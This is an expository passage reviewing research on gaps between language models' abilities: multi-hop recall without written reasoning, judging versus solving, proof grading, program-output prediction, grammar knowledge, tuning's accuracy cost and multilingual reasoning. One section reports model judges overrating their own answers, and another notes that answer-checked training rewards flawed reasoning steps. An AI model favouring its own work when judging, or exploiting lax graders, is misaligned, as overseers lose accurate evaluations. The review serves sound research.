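Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested recent open models with written reasoning switched off. Their questions chained facts from Wikidata, a public database. They kept a chain only if the model could answer every step, and discarded chains whose ends Wikidata links directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, explain that such filters are needed because a model can skip the middle steps if the start and answer of a chain have often appeared together in training.

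DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory, but at most 12% of four-step ones. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, they correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step ones. So these models show the two-step gap only when they rely on memory for the facts.

Models have not always been able to combine facts given in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of pretraining read three people's birth years and were told that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. Asked for the birth year of one of the others, they were right about 50% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. The large open models that do better are bigger and have had much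 more training, and either could explain the difference. Models still fail at harder problems. Given a list of links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the three models in Detkov and colleagues' main comparison could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern, which is evidence against the idea that size alone will fix the problem.

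The way developers train a model after pretraining may matter more. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about dates, such as which of two inventions came first, and counted only cases in which the model reliably knew each date. Qwen3-8B, which had reasoning training, failed none of 17 two-date questions. Qwen2.5-7B, which had instruction tuning, failed 12% of 25. DeepHermes-3, which had learned by imitating written reasoning, failed 47% of 19, which is close to random guessing if every question has two possible answers. But the samples are tiny, and DeepHermes comes from a different pretrained model. On questions that required six or more steps, every model failed at least two-thirds of the time.

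The only evidence of a large jump between generations is informal and comes from OpenAI's models. In September 2026, Subramani wrote 24 multi-step questions and put each one to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra at least 20 times, with an instruction to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning text. One family of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor who has an airport named after him. The versions identify the airport's city in different ways, and each row adds a step to the one before.

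| The airport serves | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, "on the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| the same, through the birth city of Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. Subramani estimates that Astra can combine at most four or five steps when some of the facts are rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The post reports no check that each model knew the individual facts, so Astra may have done better partly because it knew more of them. One author also chose all the questions, and twenty attempts at one question give little evidence of how a model would do on another.

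However, a second test had a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 sets of tasks and found much better performance on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including chains of look-ups. Its overall estimate is consistent with a UK government estimate that, without written reasoning, Astra can do mathematics tasks that take people about 30 minutes. The researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

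The gap therefore seems to have narrowed sharply in at least one product, but nobody outside OpenAI can say why. Subramani suspects a looped transformer like the one Zhang and colleagues used, which would give the model several chances to retrieve a fact. Subramani says OpenAI attributes the gain to greater intelligence, not recurrence, and Raschka treats the architecture as a rumour. If a loop is the cause, the improvement is little evidence that scale closes the gap, and models without a loop may not improve in the same way.

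### What writing the first step changes

Suppose a model is asked "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" and can write before it answers. It writes "The director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg". The name is then available from the model's first layer onwards, as if the user had asked "In what year was Steven Spielberg born?" The model no longer needs to identify the director partway through its layers, and it can use his birth year even if it learned that fact only in isolation. Yu and colleagues found that allowing written reasoning cut failures on known facts by a factor of three to five.

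Writing out its reasoning does not help a model that can't recall the first step. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it would have had little to write if asked "In what year was Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son born?" Knowing Cruise's birth year would not have helped, because the model could not recall from her name that Cruise was her son.

A model that can write out its reasoning can sometimes recover a reversed fact by generating candidates and checking them. To name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it can list famous actors, recall each one's mother and stop when the name matches, which uses the fact only in the direction it learned. This works if the right candidate comes up, but the question doesn't even mention that her son is an actor. Thinking probably recovers some reversed facts, since Calderon and colleagues found that it helps recall in tests that included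 reversed questions. For an obscure parent with an obscure child, the model would have no obvious candidates to try.

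## On hard problems, does checking improve faster than solving?

Listing candidate answers and checking each one helps a model only if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim in *UQ* that this advantage grows as models improve. They found that as OpenAI's models got stronger, their accuracy on very hard questions rose more for judging answers than for giving them. Most of the gain in judging came from calling more answers wrong, which raises accuracy when nearly every answer is wrong. Newer models are better at judging, most clearly when they check mathematical proofs, but the evidence that judging has improved faster than solving is weak.

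### Judging answers that are mostly wrong

Nie and colleagues collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and wanted models to screen proposed answers. Because these questions have no answer key, the researchers tested the screening on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions with known answers. Each model answered 500 of the exam's questions without multiple-choice options and judged the other models' answers without seeing the key. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly and was right in 65% of its judgments.

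A judge could probably have beaten 65% by rejecting every answer unread, because most of the answers were wrong. The main table of judging results covers 500 answers, 100 from each of five models, and gives each judge's accuracy, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that it accepts). We can work out the counts from these percentages. With a plain prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a recall of 90.77%, which is 59 out of 65, and a precision of 13.26%, which is 59 out of 445. So 65 of the 500 answers were right, and Claude accepted 445. It was correct on the 59 right answers it accepted and the 49 wrong answers it rejected, a total of 108, which matches the published accuracy of 21.6%.

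All but two of the rows are consistent with a total of about 65 right answers. The two exceptions, both for Claude, may cover different samples. A judge that rejected every answer would therefore score 87.0%, higher than any judge in the table. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
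|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 24.0% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 13% | 55% |
| o3-mini, structured prompt | 28.6% | 15.2% | 98.5% | 18% | 58% |
| o3, plain prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% | 55% | 67% |
| o3, structured prompt | 70.6% | 22.0% | 50.0% | 74% | 62% |
| o3, structured prompt, majority of three verdicts | 72.6% | 26.9% | 64.6% | 74% | 69% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, several rounds of checks | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% | 94% | 60% |
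| Rejecting everything | 87.0% | undefined | 0% | 100% | 50% |

From o3-mini to o3, accuracy rose by 34 points with the plain prompt and 42 with the structured one, but balanced accuracy rose by only 12 and 4. With the plain prompt, o3-mini accepted 441 of the 500 answers and o3 accepted 246. The 12-point gain is too large to be chance. The 4-point gain could be chance, because only 65 of the answers were right, which gives o3's recall a standard error of about 6 points.

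Since o3 answered only 20% of the questions correctly, its lead over o3-mini in answering cannot exceed 20 points. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, so gains in judging need to be doubled for a fair comparison with gains in solving. The doubled gains are about 24 or 7 points, depending on the prompt, so judging may have improved slightly faster than solving or much more slowly. o3-mini is also a smaller model than o3, so the comparison mixes the effects of size and generation. The trend became noisier when Nie and colleagues added two more models.

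o3 can still tell right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance. With the structured prompt, it accepted half of the right answers, and 22% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 13% of all the answers. Claude's plain verdicts were almost worthless, since 13.3% of the answers it accepted were right, barely more than the 13% overall. Asking o3 three times and taking the majority verdict gave the best balanced accuracy. The more elaborate method in the table accepted only 40 answers, of which 16 were right. That may still suit Nie and colleagues, who wanted to save human experts' time.

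They then used o3 to screen answers to the unsolved questions in several rounds. At least one model's answer passed on 144 of the 500 questions. Human reviewers checked 91 of these and found right answers to 10, or 11%. On the exam questions, 31% of the answers that passed the same screening were right. Right answers are probably rarer on unsolved questions, which would lower precision. The reviewers' sample also leans towards wrong answers, because they are easier to settle. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent works, which the screening did not catch.

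### Do models favour their own answers?

Nie and colleagues compared each model's true accuracy with the accuracy each judge gave it. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers far more than other models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated all models' answers, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's. The bias was smaller in o3 than in o3-mini but did not disappear. Several rounds of screening with o3 removed most of the bias.

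This measure mixes favouritism with leniency. A judge that accepts everything overrates every model, and the weakest models most. The measure can also make a poor judge look fair. In the several-round screening, o3 accepted 71 of 496 answers, which put the models' overall accuracy at 14.3%, close to the true 12.9% (64 right answers). But only 22 of the 71 accepted answers were right. The 49 wrong answers o3 accepted nearly offset the 42 right answers it rejected.

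A better test is whether a model misses more errors in its own work than other judges do. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to competition problems and then judged all the solutions step by step. Gemini accepted 93% of the right steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, which looks like favouritism. But both Gemini and GPT-5 missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in the others', so some of the apparent bias may arise because Gemini's errors are hard to see.

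Nie and colleagues also report that better solvers are not always better judges. o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged more accurately. With several rounds of checks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged more accurately than o3-mini (73.2% against 34.4%), though o3-mini was the better solver. But Claude had only become much stricter, and o3-mini has the higher balanced accuracy, about 60% against 51%. The table has no separate results for Gemini, so its comparison with o3 can't be checked this way.

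Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both solvers and judges on about 4,400 problems. Better solvers were generally better judges. The relationship was roughly linear on problems of medium difficulty, but solving ability made little difference to judging on easy problems and helped on hard ones only beyond a threshold.

Two other results from the study suggest that a judge's task gets harder as solvers improve. Judges recognised right answers less often on harder problems, perhaps because a judge often solves the problem itself and rejects the right answer when its own is wrong. They also caught a smaller share of errors when a stronger model had written the answer, so a judge has to improve to keep catching the same share.

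### The generative AI paradox

In 2023 the best-known gap was in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were often better than people at writing responses but worse at choosing among them. Workers who compared responses for *The Generative AI Paradox* often preferred GPT-4's to those written by people, usually because GPT-4's were longer, more informative or more elegant.

West and colleagues suggest several causes besides training that rewards expert-like text. Because a model learns from text by many authors, its writing may have the right overall style but details that don't fit together. Developers may also have worked harder on improving models' writing than their understanding, because people find writing harder and so value it more. All these possible causes lie in how developers build models, but West and colleagues also expected weaker models to show the paradox more strongly,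 as GPT-3.5 often did compared with GPT-4. If that expectation is right, the gap should shrink as models improve.

Later work gives only a partial test. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) shows GPT-4 answering a question correctly and then marking the same answer wrong, though marking should be the easier task. One such case proves little, because a model that judges correctly 90% of the time would reject about a tenth of its own right answers even if it had no special trouble with its own work. Davidson and colleagues found that models recognise facts before they can state them. They think this is compatible with the paradox, because the two concern different classes of task and need not have the same cause.

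Neither of these later works repeats West and colleagues' comparison with people. Research on mathematical proofs mostly compares models' verdicts with those of experts, and models have clearly improved on that measure.

### Judging mathematical proofs

A judge has to check every step of a proof because there is no short final answer to look up. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent competitions and 200 solutions by the three models. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and counted any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right.

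The study gives each judge's balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean of its two success rates, from which both rates can be calculated. The higher rate in the table is the share of right steps accepted, since the judges tended to be lenient.

| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning training** | | | |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 98% | 10% | 54.3% |
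| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 56.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 96% | 28% | 61.8% |
| **With reasoning training** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 48% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 70.6% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86.5% |

The newer models reject more here too, but not simply because they are stricter. GPT-5 accepted nearly as many right steps as GPT-4.1 and caught more than five times as many wrong ones. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same month, and the 22-point difference between them is hard to explain without reasoning training, though they differ in other ways. More reasoning effort also helped, raising gpt-oss-120B's harmonic mean from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts did not help the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

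Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking a solution is easier than writing it. For each of the three models, they compared the share of steps it got right with the share of its own steps it judged correctly. The second share was higher on nearly every problem. But the two shares are equal for a model that accepts every step, and the second is higher for any model that rejects more wrong steps than right ones, which even a weak judge may do. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72, yet its balanced accuracy in judging whole solutions was 78%. That suggests checking was easier for Claude, but the two figures are on different scales. The study doesn't show which ability improves faster, because it scored only three models as solvers, all from 2025.

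Human graders disagree too. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges of proofs were 90.4% accurate, compared with 89.3% for GPT-5, 83.1% for o3 and 80.9% for DeepSeek-R1. The margins of error were about three to five points, so GPT-5's accuracy was indistinguishable from the humans'. These raw accuracies depend on what share of the proofs were correct.

GPT-5 did worse at checking proofs of two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025). A much weaker model had written the 48 proofs, all of them wrong, yet GPT-5 accepted seven. If one proof in 20 were right, and GPT-5 accepted every right proof and about 15% of wrong ones, only about a quarter of the proofs it accepted would be right.

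Even strong models' verdicts depend heavily on the prompt. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on proofs that experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini at low reasoning effort. Higher effort made verdicts more consistent from run to run, but the best accuracy came at low effort. A prompt demanding strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27 points, mainly because the model rejected correct proofs.

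The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated a faulty argument as if it were sound, and sometimes they supplied a missing argument themselves and then passed the proof. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that avoid these mistakes. They settled on collecting 12 verdicts from eight prompts and accepting a proof only if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, so some of the difference between large and small judges comes from how they are prompted.

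A similar trade-off appears outside pure mathematics. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) first tests models without warning them that half of the engineering problems are impossible. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible ones in 12 of 90 replies. Yang and Wang then retested four models from one company, asking them to name any flaw. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three of the four solved fewer of the sound ones.

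Grading on a scale is harder than saying yes or no. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had models grade the 48 results from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with experts by quadratic weighted kappa,

1 − Σ*w*<sub>ij</sub>*O*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ*w*<sub>ij</sub>*E*<sub>ij</sub>, where *w*<sub>ij</sub> = (*i* − *j*)² / 49.

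*O*<sub>ij</sub> is how often one grader gives *i* and the other gives *j*, and *E*<sub>ij</sub> is how often this would happen by chance. The weights make a four-point disagreement count 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Models that saw only the problem and the solution reached at most 0.53, and those with a reference solution and a marking scheme stayed below 0.70.

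Ospanov and colleagues improved some models' grading by having them argue for each possible grade and then judge the arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.45 to 0.63, but the method needs a reference solution. The study covered 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little. The errors were also deliberately subtle, so the study may understate how well models grade ordinary mistakes.

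Results from research-level computer science look better. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests models on theorems from recent papers and uses a language model to judge the proofs. One of its authors reviewed 10 accepted proofs by GPT-5.5 and found all of them correct. With only 10 proofs reviewed, a quarter of the judge's approvals could still be wrong, and the review doesn't show how many correct proofs the judge rejected.

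### Predicting what a program does

Writing a program and predicting what a program does are the coding counterparts of producing and understanding. *ReMind* (2025) gives the example of a line of code that adds one to each number in a list. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 1, a model should predict 2, 3, 3, 2 without running the code.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested this on 400 cases. Models did much better with reasoning switched on. The best setting predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of cases with shorter inputs but only 77.0% with longer ones. A constant chance of error at each step could explain this drop if the longer inputs took about 3.6 times as many steps.

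The same setting scored below 66% when it had to predict a program's state partway through. A model that reached the right output by working through each step correctly would also get the intermediate states right, so it should score at least as high on states as on outputs, unless the questions about states ask for more detail. *CoRE*, a 2026 benchmark for code (unrelated to the mathematics study *CORE*), found more direct evidence of a shortcut. Models sometimes gave the right output but the wrong intermediate states, and their scores varied widely between programs that do the same thing in different ways.

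These studies show that a correct prediction doesn't prove that a model followed the program. They don't show that models write code better than they understand it, because neither study compares a model's score for writing a program with its score for predicting what that program does.

Besides predicting a program's output, a model can check code by finding a counterexample, a valid input that makes the program fail. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) proposes asking models to do this. Running the program can confirm a counterexample, but not a bare verdict of "wrong". A model also can't earn credit by rejecting every program, because it has to find an input that exposes a real fault.

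### Why checking stays hard without a checker

When software can check the answer, a model's own judgement matters less. Nie and colleagues note that software can run a program on difficult test inputs, check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean step by step, and test whether an answer in physics or chemistry obeys conservation laws. They left such checks out of their own screening because they wanted methods that would work on every subject.

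Most proofs are written in ordinary prose, and according to Naik and colleagues, programs that translate prose into formal language still handle the breadth and ambiguity of prose poorly. Without a formal proof or a reference solution, the judge has to work out what a correct argument would look like, which is nearly as hard as solving the problem. This may explain why the models Ospanov and colleagues tested did so much worse without the reference solution. A new theorem has no reference solution, and writing a good marking scheme without one is an unsolved problem.

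Reinforcement learning widens the difference between subjects with and without an automatic checker, because every attempt needs a reward and there are far too many attempts for experts to mark. Pandit and colleagues explain that open reasoning models have improved mostly by training on problems whose final answers software can compare with a known solution. This training also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) identifies the same problem in training models to predict program outputs, and also rewards a model for predicting the program's state at several checkpoints. This works for code because a computer can record the true state at each checkpoint.

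When no such record exists, developers could use another language model as the judge. Training learns from the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers, which then equals the judge's *J*, the factor by which an unreliable grader shrinks real differences. *J* is 1 for an error-free checker. For judging proof steps, it is about 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1, and it was about 0.24 for o3 on the exam questions with the structured prompt. A smaller difference makes learning slower and noisier. Errors that the judge regularly overlooks are worse, because training reinforces them, as it can in consistency fine-tuning.

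Some methods improve a model by having it judge its own work. Davidson and colleagues note that these methods assume the model judges better than it produces, and that this assumption is fragile when the judge is imperfect. They also cite a theory in which such training makes the two abilities converge. If the gap closes this way, the model may have learned only what it could learn from its own judgement, without mastering the subject.

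## What do size, instruction tuning and reasoning training each change?

In the best-matched comparisons, larger models narrow most gaps by improving at the weaker ability. Instruction tuning can narrow a gap by making a model worse at the stronger ability. Written reasoning greatly helps small models with problems a person could work out on paper, but it doesn't make them consistent. Several early reasoning models solved a simple puzzle with one set of numbers and failed it with another.

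These findings come from comparing different sizes of one model family, the same model before and after tuning, or the same model with its reasoning mode on and off.

### Knowing the grammar but failing the question

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested 23 open models, each in a base and a tuned version, on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair has a mistake in agreement, such as "The points system act as a guide". In the probability test, they recorded which sentence the model rated as more probable. In the chat test, they asked the model which sentence was grammatically correct and told it to reply only with 1 or 2. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

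They call the difference between a tuned model's two scores the *inarticulate gap*. If it is positive, the model leans towards correct grammar in its own predictions but can't reliably pick out the correct sentence when asked. With invented facts, by contrast, models recognised a fact before they could state it. The likely reason is that nearly every sentence in pretraining gives a model practice at grammatical agreement, but very few discuss it.

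The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 3, averaged over all 101 languages.

| Parameters | Base, probability test | Base, chat test | Tuned, probability test | Tuned, chat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.3% | 49.6% | 68.0% | 54.7% |
| 4 billion | 81.4% | 60.0% | 74.4% | 65.6% |
| 12 billion | 83.5% | 65.9% | 77.9% | 72.2% |
| 27 billion | 84.2% | 73.2% | 79.5% | 74.0% |

From the smallest base model to the largest, accuracy rose by 7 points on the probability test and by 24 on the chat test. Chat accuracy started lower, so the gap between the two shrank from 28 points to 11. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, which include English and Polish, the gap shrank from 47 points to 7.

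Tuning also narrowed the gap at every size, but partly by lowering scores on the probability test. At 27 billion parameters, the gap fell from 11.0 points to 5.4. The lower probability score accounted for 4.7 of those 5.6 points, and better chat answers for only 0.9. At 1 billion parameters, tuning raised the chat score by 5 points and lowered the probability score by 9. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean better performance.

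Gemma 3 has the most regular results of the six families. In Meta's Llama 3, the tuned models' gap stayed at about 21 points from 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3, tuning sometimes widened the gap. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it went from −3 to 43 points in the seven best-documented languages. Scores on the probability test can't exceed 100%, so a 43-point gap means the model got at most 57% of the chat questions right. A model that always replied "1" would do nearly as well, because the correct sentence came first about half the time.

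Qwen3 can write out long reasoning before it answers, and Chen and Jumelet switched this off to treat all the model families alike. The 8-billion-parameter model may have failed because it had to answer without reasoning first. But the 14-billion-parameter version, also with reasoning off, had a gap of only 5 points in the same languages, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Comparing models of similar size from different generations gives a clearer result. Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 35 billion each use about 3 billion of them at a time. The gap was 9.0 points in the Qwen3 base model and 1.5 in the Qwen3.5 base model, and tuning changed neither by much. The gap therefore narrowed during pretraining. The developers haven't published their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was more text, better text or something else.

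The chat test also measures more than grammar. Chen and Jumelet cite Hu and Levy's objection that a model can fail such questions because it handles instructions badly. The results support this objection. The largest tuned models of the six families scored between 75% and 82% on the probability test but between 55% and 82% on the chat test.

For languages with little text on the web, the gap was small at every size of tuned Gemma 3, moving from 3.5 points to 4.7. Even the largest model scored only 62% on the probability test in those languages, which is close to guessing, so the gap was small because the models had little knowledge that they could fail to express.

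### What tuning takes away

Chen and Jumelet call the fall in the probability score after tuning the *alignment tax*. They divide it by how far the base model was above chance:

(*A*<sub>base</sub> − *A*<sub>tuned</sub>) / (*A*<sub>base</sub> − 0.5).

The accuracy of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters fell from 99.2% to 96.2% in English and from 92.2% to 84.3% in Hebrew. It lost 6% of its accuracy above chance in English and 19% in Hebrew.

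Size reduced the tax, though unevenly. Between 1 and 27 billion parameters, the tax fell from 23.4% to 7.1% in the best-documented languages and from 35.9% to 20.6% in the least documented ones. The last figure is uncertain because some of those languages have only a few dozen test sentences. Size explains little of the difference between model families. TinyAya, with 3.35 billion parameters, had a tax of 1.4%, while Gemma 4, with 31 billion, had a tax of 30.9%. The difference presumably comes from how each developer tunes its models, but none has documented its method well enough for anyone to check.

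The drop in accuracy after tuning is a net figure. Gemma 4 got 14.5% of the pairs right before tuning and wrong afterwards, and 2.9% wrong before and right afterwards. The pairs it lost were mostly ones where its preference for the correct sentence had been weaker, but in the typical lost pair the base model had still given the correct sentence about 150 times the probability of the wrong one.

Part of the tax could be an artefact of the test. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on bare sentences and tuned models on the same sentences in a chat format. A model tuned for conversation may assign odd probabilities to a sentence about a points system that appears without context. One variation of the test partly addresses this by putting a short statement in the target language, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", before each sentence. Nearly all the models improved, but the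 base version beat the tuned version in all 23 pairs, whereas the tuned version had come out ahead in four without the statement. Uncertainty about the language therefore doesn't fully explain the tax. Scoring the tuned models on bare sentences as well would separate lost knowledge from the effect of the chat format.

The best-known earlier warning about tuning is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), in which Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The larger and more heavily tuned models answered more questions correctly, but they still made mistakes on questions that people find easy. They also declined to answer less often and gave wrong answers instead. Not all later models have followed this pattern. GPT 5.4 Nano, for example, refused many of Davidson and colleagues' questions about share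 prices and basketball scores. Zhou and colleagues' comparison also did not separate the effects of size and tuning. In Chen and Jumelet's matched pairs, size often raised the score on the probability test while tuning lowered it.

### Switching reasoning on and off

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* is the cleanest test of written reasoning. It has 100 school mathematics problems in 15 languages, translated with the help of language models and corrected by native speakers. Each problem is a template that a program fills with new names and numbers to make 20 versions. The gap is between languages, as when a model solves a problem in English but fails the same problem in Marathi. This is a looser kind of gap than one between explaining and applying, but it is easier to isolate what changes it.

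Qwen3 comes in six sizes, and each can run with its reasoning mode on or off.

| Parameters | English, off → on | Other 14 languages, off → on | Gap, off | Gap, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 57.0% → 77.3% | 21.1% → 44.0% | 35.9 | 33.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% → 90.3% | 55.6% → 74.4% | 27.5 | 16.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.8% → 94.8% | 79.8% → 87.1% | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| 8 billion | 94.3% → 95.5% | 84.4% → 89.4% | 9.9 | 6.1 |
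| 14 billion | 96.5% → 96.2% | 88.9% → 91.4% | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| 32 billion | 96.1% → 97.5% | 90.5% → 92.8% | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The gap was smaller with reasoning on at every model size. The effect can be large, since the 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning left the same gap as the 14-billion-parameter model without it. The two modes differ less than their labels suggest, because both used a prompt to solve each problem step by step. The models wrote a short solution with reasoning off and a long one with it on.

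Most of the narrowing, though, comes from English accuracy nearing its maximum. Only the smallest model had plenty of room to improve in every language. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 20 points in English and 23 in the other languages, so the gap barely changed. Neither size nor reasoning closed the gap when measured by errors. The models made about two to three times as many mistakes in the other languages as in English, with no steady trend across the table. By this measure, Qwen3 improved at mathematics at roughly the same rate in all 15 languages.

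The study's own analysis uses the odds of success, which are less sensitive to ceilings than percentage points. It finds that reasoning helps somewhat more in languages with less text on the web. But once the researchers removed the models near the ceiling, only three with both reasoning and non-reasoning modes remained, too few to tell whether the effect of reasoning would survive. They also found that neither size nor reasoning reliably helps with languages whose grammar is very different from that of English.

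The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI come closer to testing the effect of reasoning training than switching a reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the training unchanged. At 7 billion parameters, the version tuned for ordinary instructions got 91.8% right in English and 49.0% in the other languages, and the version trained to reason at length got 95.5% and 72.0%. The gap fell from 43 points to 24, but both versions' error rates were about six times as high in the other languages as in English.

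To find where in a solution performance starts to differ between languages, the study also counted how often the model's text contained the numbers from the problem, the correct intermediate results and the correct final answer. How well documented the language is mattered more than twice as much for the final answer as for picking up the numbers. Models seem to read a Marathi problem fairly well but fall behind as they work through it, so extra written steps could help.

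### One puzzle, different numbers

If a model works out its answers, it should still get an easy problem right when the numbers change. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* with a puzzle in which Alice has some number of brothers and some number of sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself.

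Nezhurina and colleagues used four versions of the problem with different small numbers and asked each model at least 30 times per version. GPT-4 got one version right nearly every time and another almost never. It had 60 attempts per version, so the standard error is at most 6.5 points and chance can't explain the difference. When asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, the models did well on every version, so the failures didn't come from trouble with families or addition. The models could count Alice as a girl but often failed to count her as her brother's sister.

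Publishing a puzzle can make it a less reliable test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the puzzle became public, solved the original almost perfectly but did badly on a close, unpublished variant. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced the pattern by training Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on versions of the original. Its score rose from almost zero to almost perfect on most of them, but it still failed the variant. A later model's high score on the original is therefore weak evidence that the weakness the puzzle exposed has gone.

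Nezhurina and colleagues therefore tested reasoning models on versions less likely to have appeared in training data, including one in which male and female friends replace the brothers and sisters. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on that version and o1-mini 53%. Across three such puzzles, the largest models without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, scored well below 20%. The reasoning models did clearly better, but the scores of R1 and most of the others still varied widely between versions that differed only in their numbers. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less and averaged above 70% on the three puzzles. The researchers could not rule out that similar puzzles were in these two models' training data.

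An average over reasoning models hides large differences between them. Two of the models tested on the friends puzzle were based on 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and trained to imitate written reasoning. One, s1.1, scored 70%, the best result in the published comparison. The other, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.3%, although it solved 94% of the problems in a standard set of competition mathematics. So this kind of training doesn't have a single effect on reliability. However, the study used few kinds of puzzle, and its models predate mid-2025.

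In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a broader test with 30,000 school problems, models scored an average of 3.1 points lower with new names and numbers than with the original, widely published wording. The study reports that this drop is unrelated to a model's accuracy, but it used a straight-line correlation, which can miss a curved relationship. There were drops of 1 to 2 points among both the weakest and the strongest models, and of 5 to 8 points for several in the middle. The weakest have little accuracy to lose, while the strongest may be less sensitive to wording or may just be near the maximum score. Qwen3 lost less with reasoning on than with it off at five of the six sizes, but the differences were too small to mean much.

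### Why reasoning training helps some abilities more than others

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever habits lead to rewarded answers. Suppose a model has several habits it could follow when it reasons. Let *p* be the probability that it follows a given habit, *r* the share of those attempts that earn the reward, and *R* the share across all attempts. In the simplest form of the method, each round of training raises the model's preference for the habit in proportion to

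*p*(*r* − *R*).

Suppose a model substitutes its answer back into the equation in 10% of its attempts, and is right in 80% of those (*r* = 0.8) and 50% of the rest. Its overall success rate *R* is then 0.53, and the push is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.53) = 0.027, so the model will check its answers this way more often. If the question asks for a lottery number the model never learned, every habit fails equally, so *r* equals *R* and training has nothing to strengthen. If the question is whether a worried boyfriend is being cynical, no program can grade the answer, so there is usually no reward, and any gain has to come from habits learned on other tasks.

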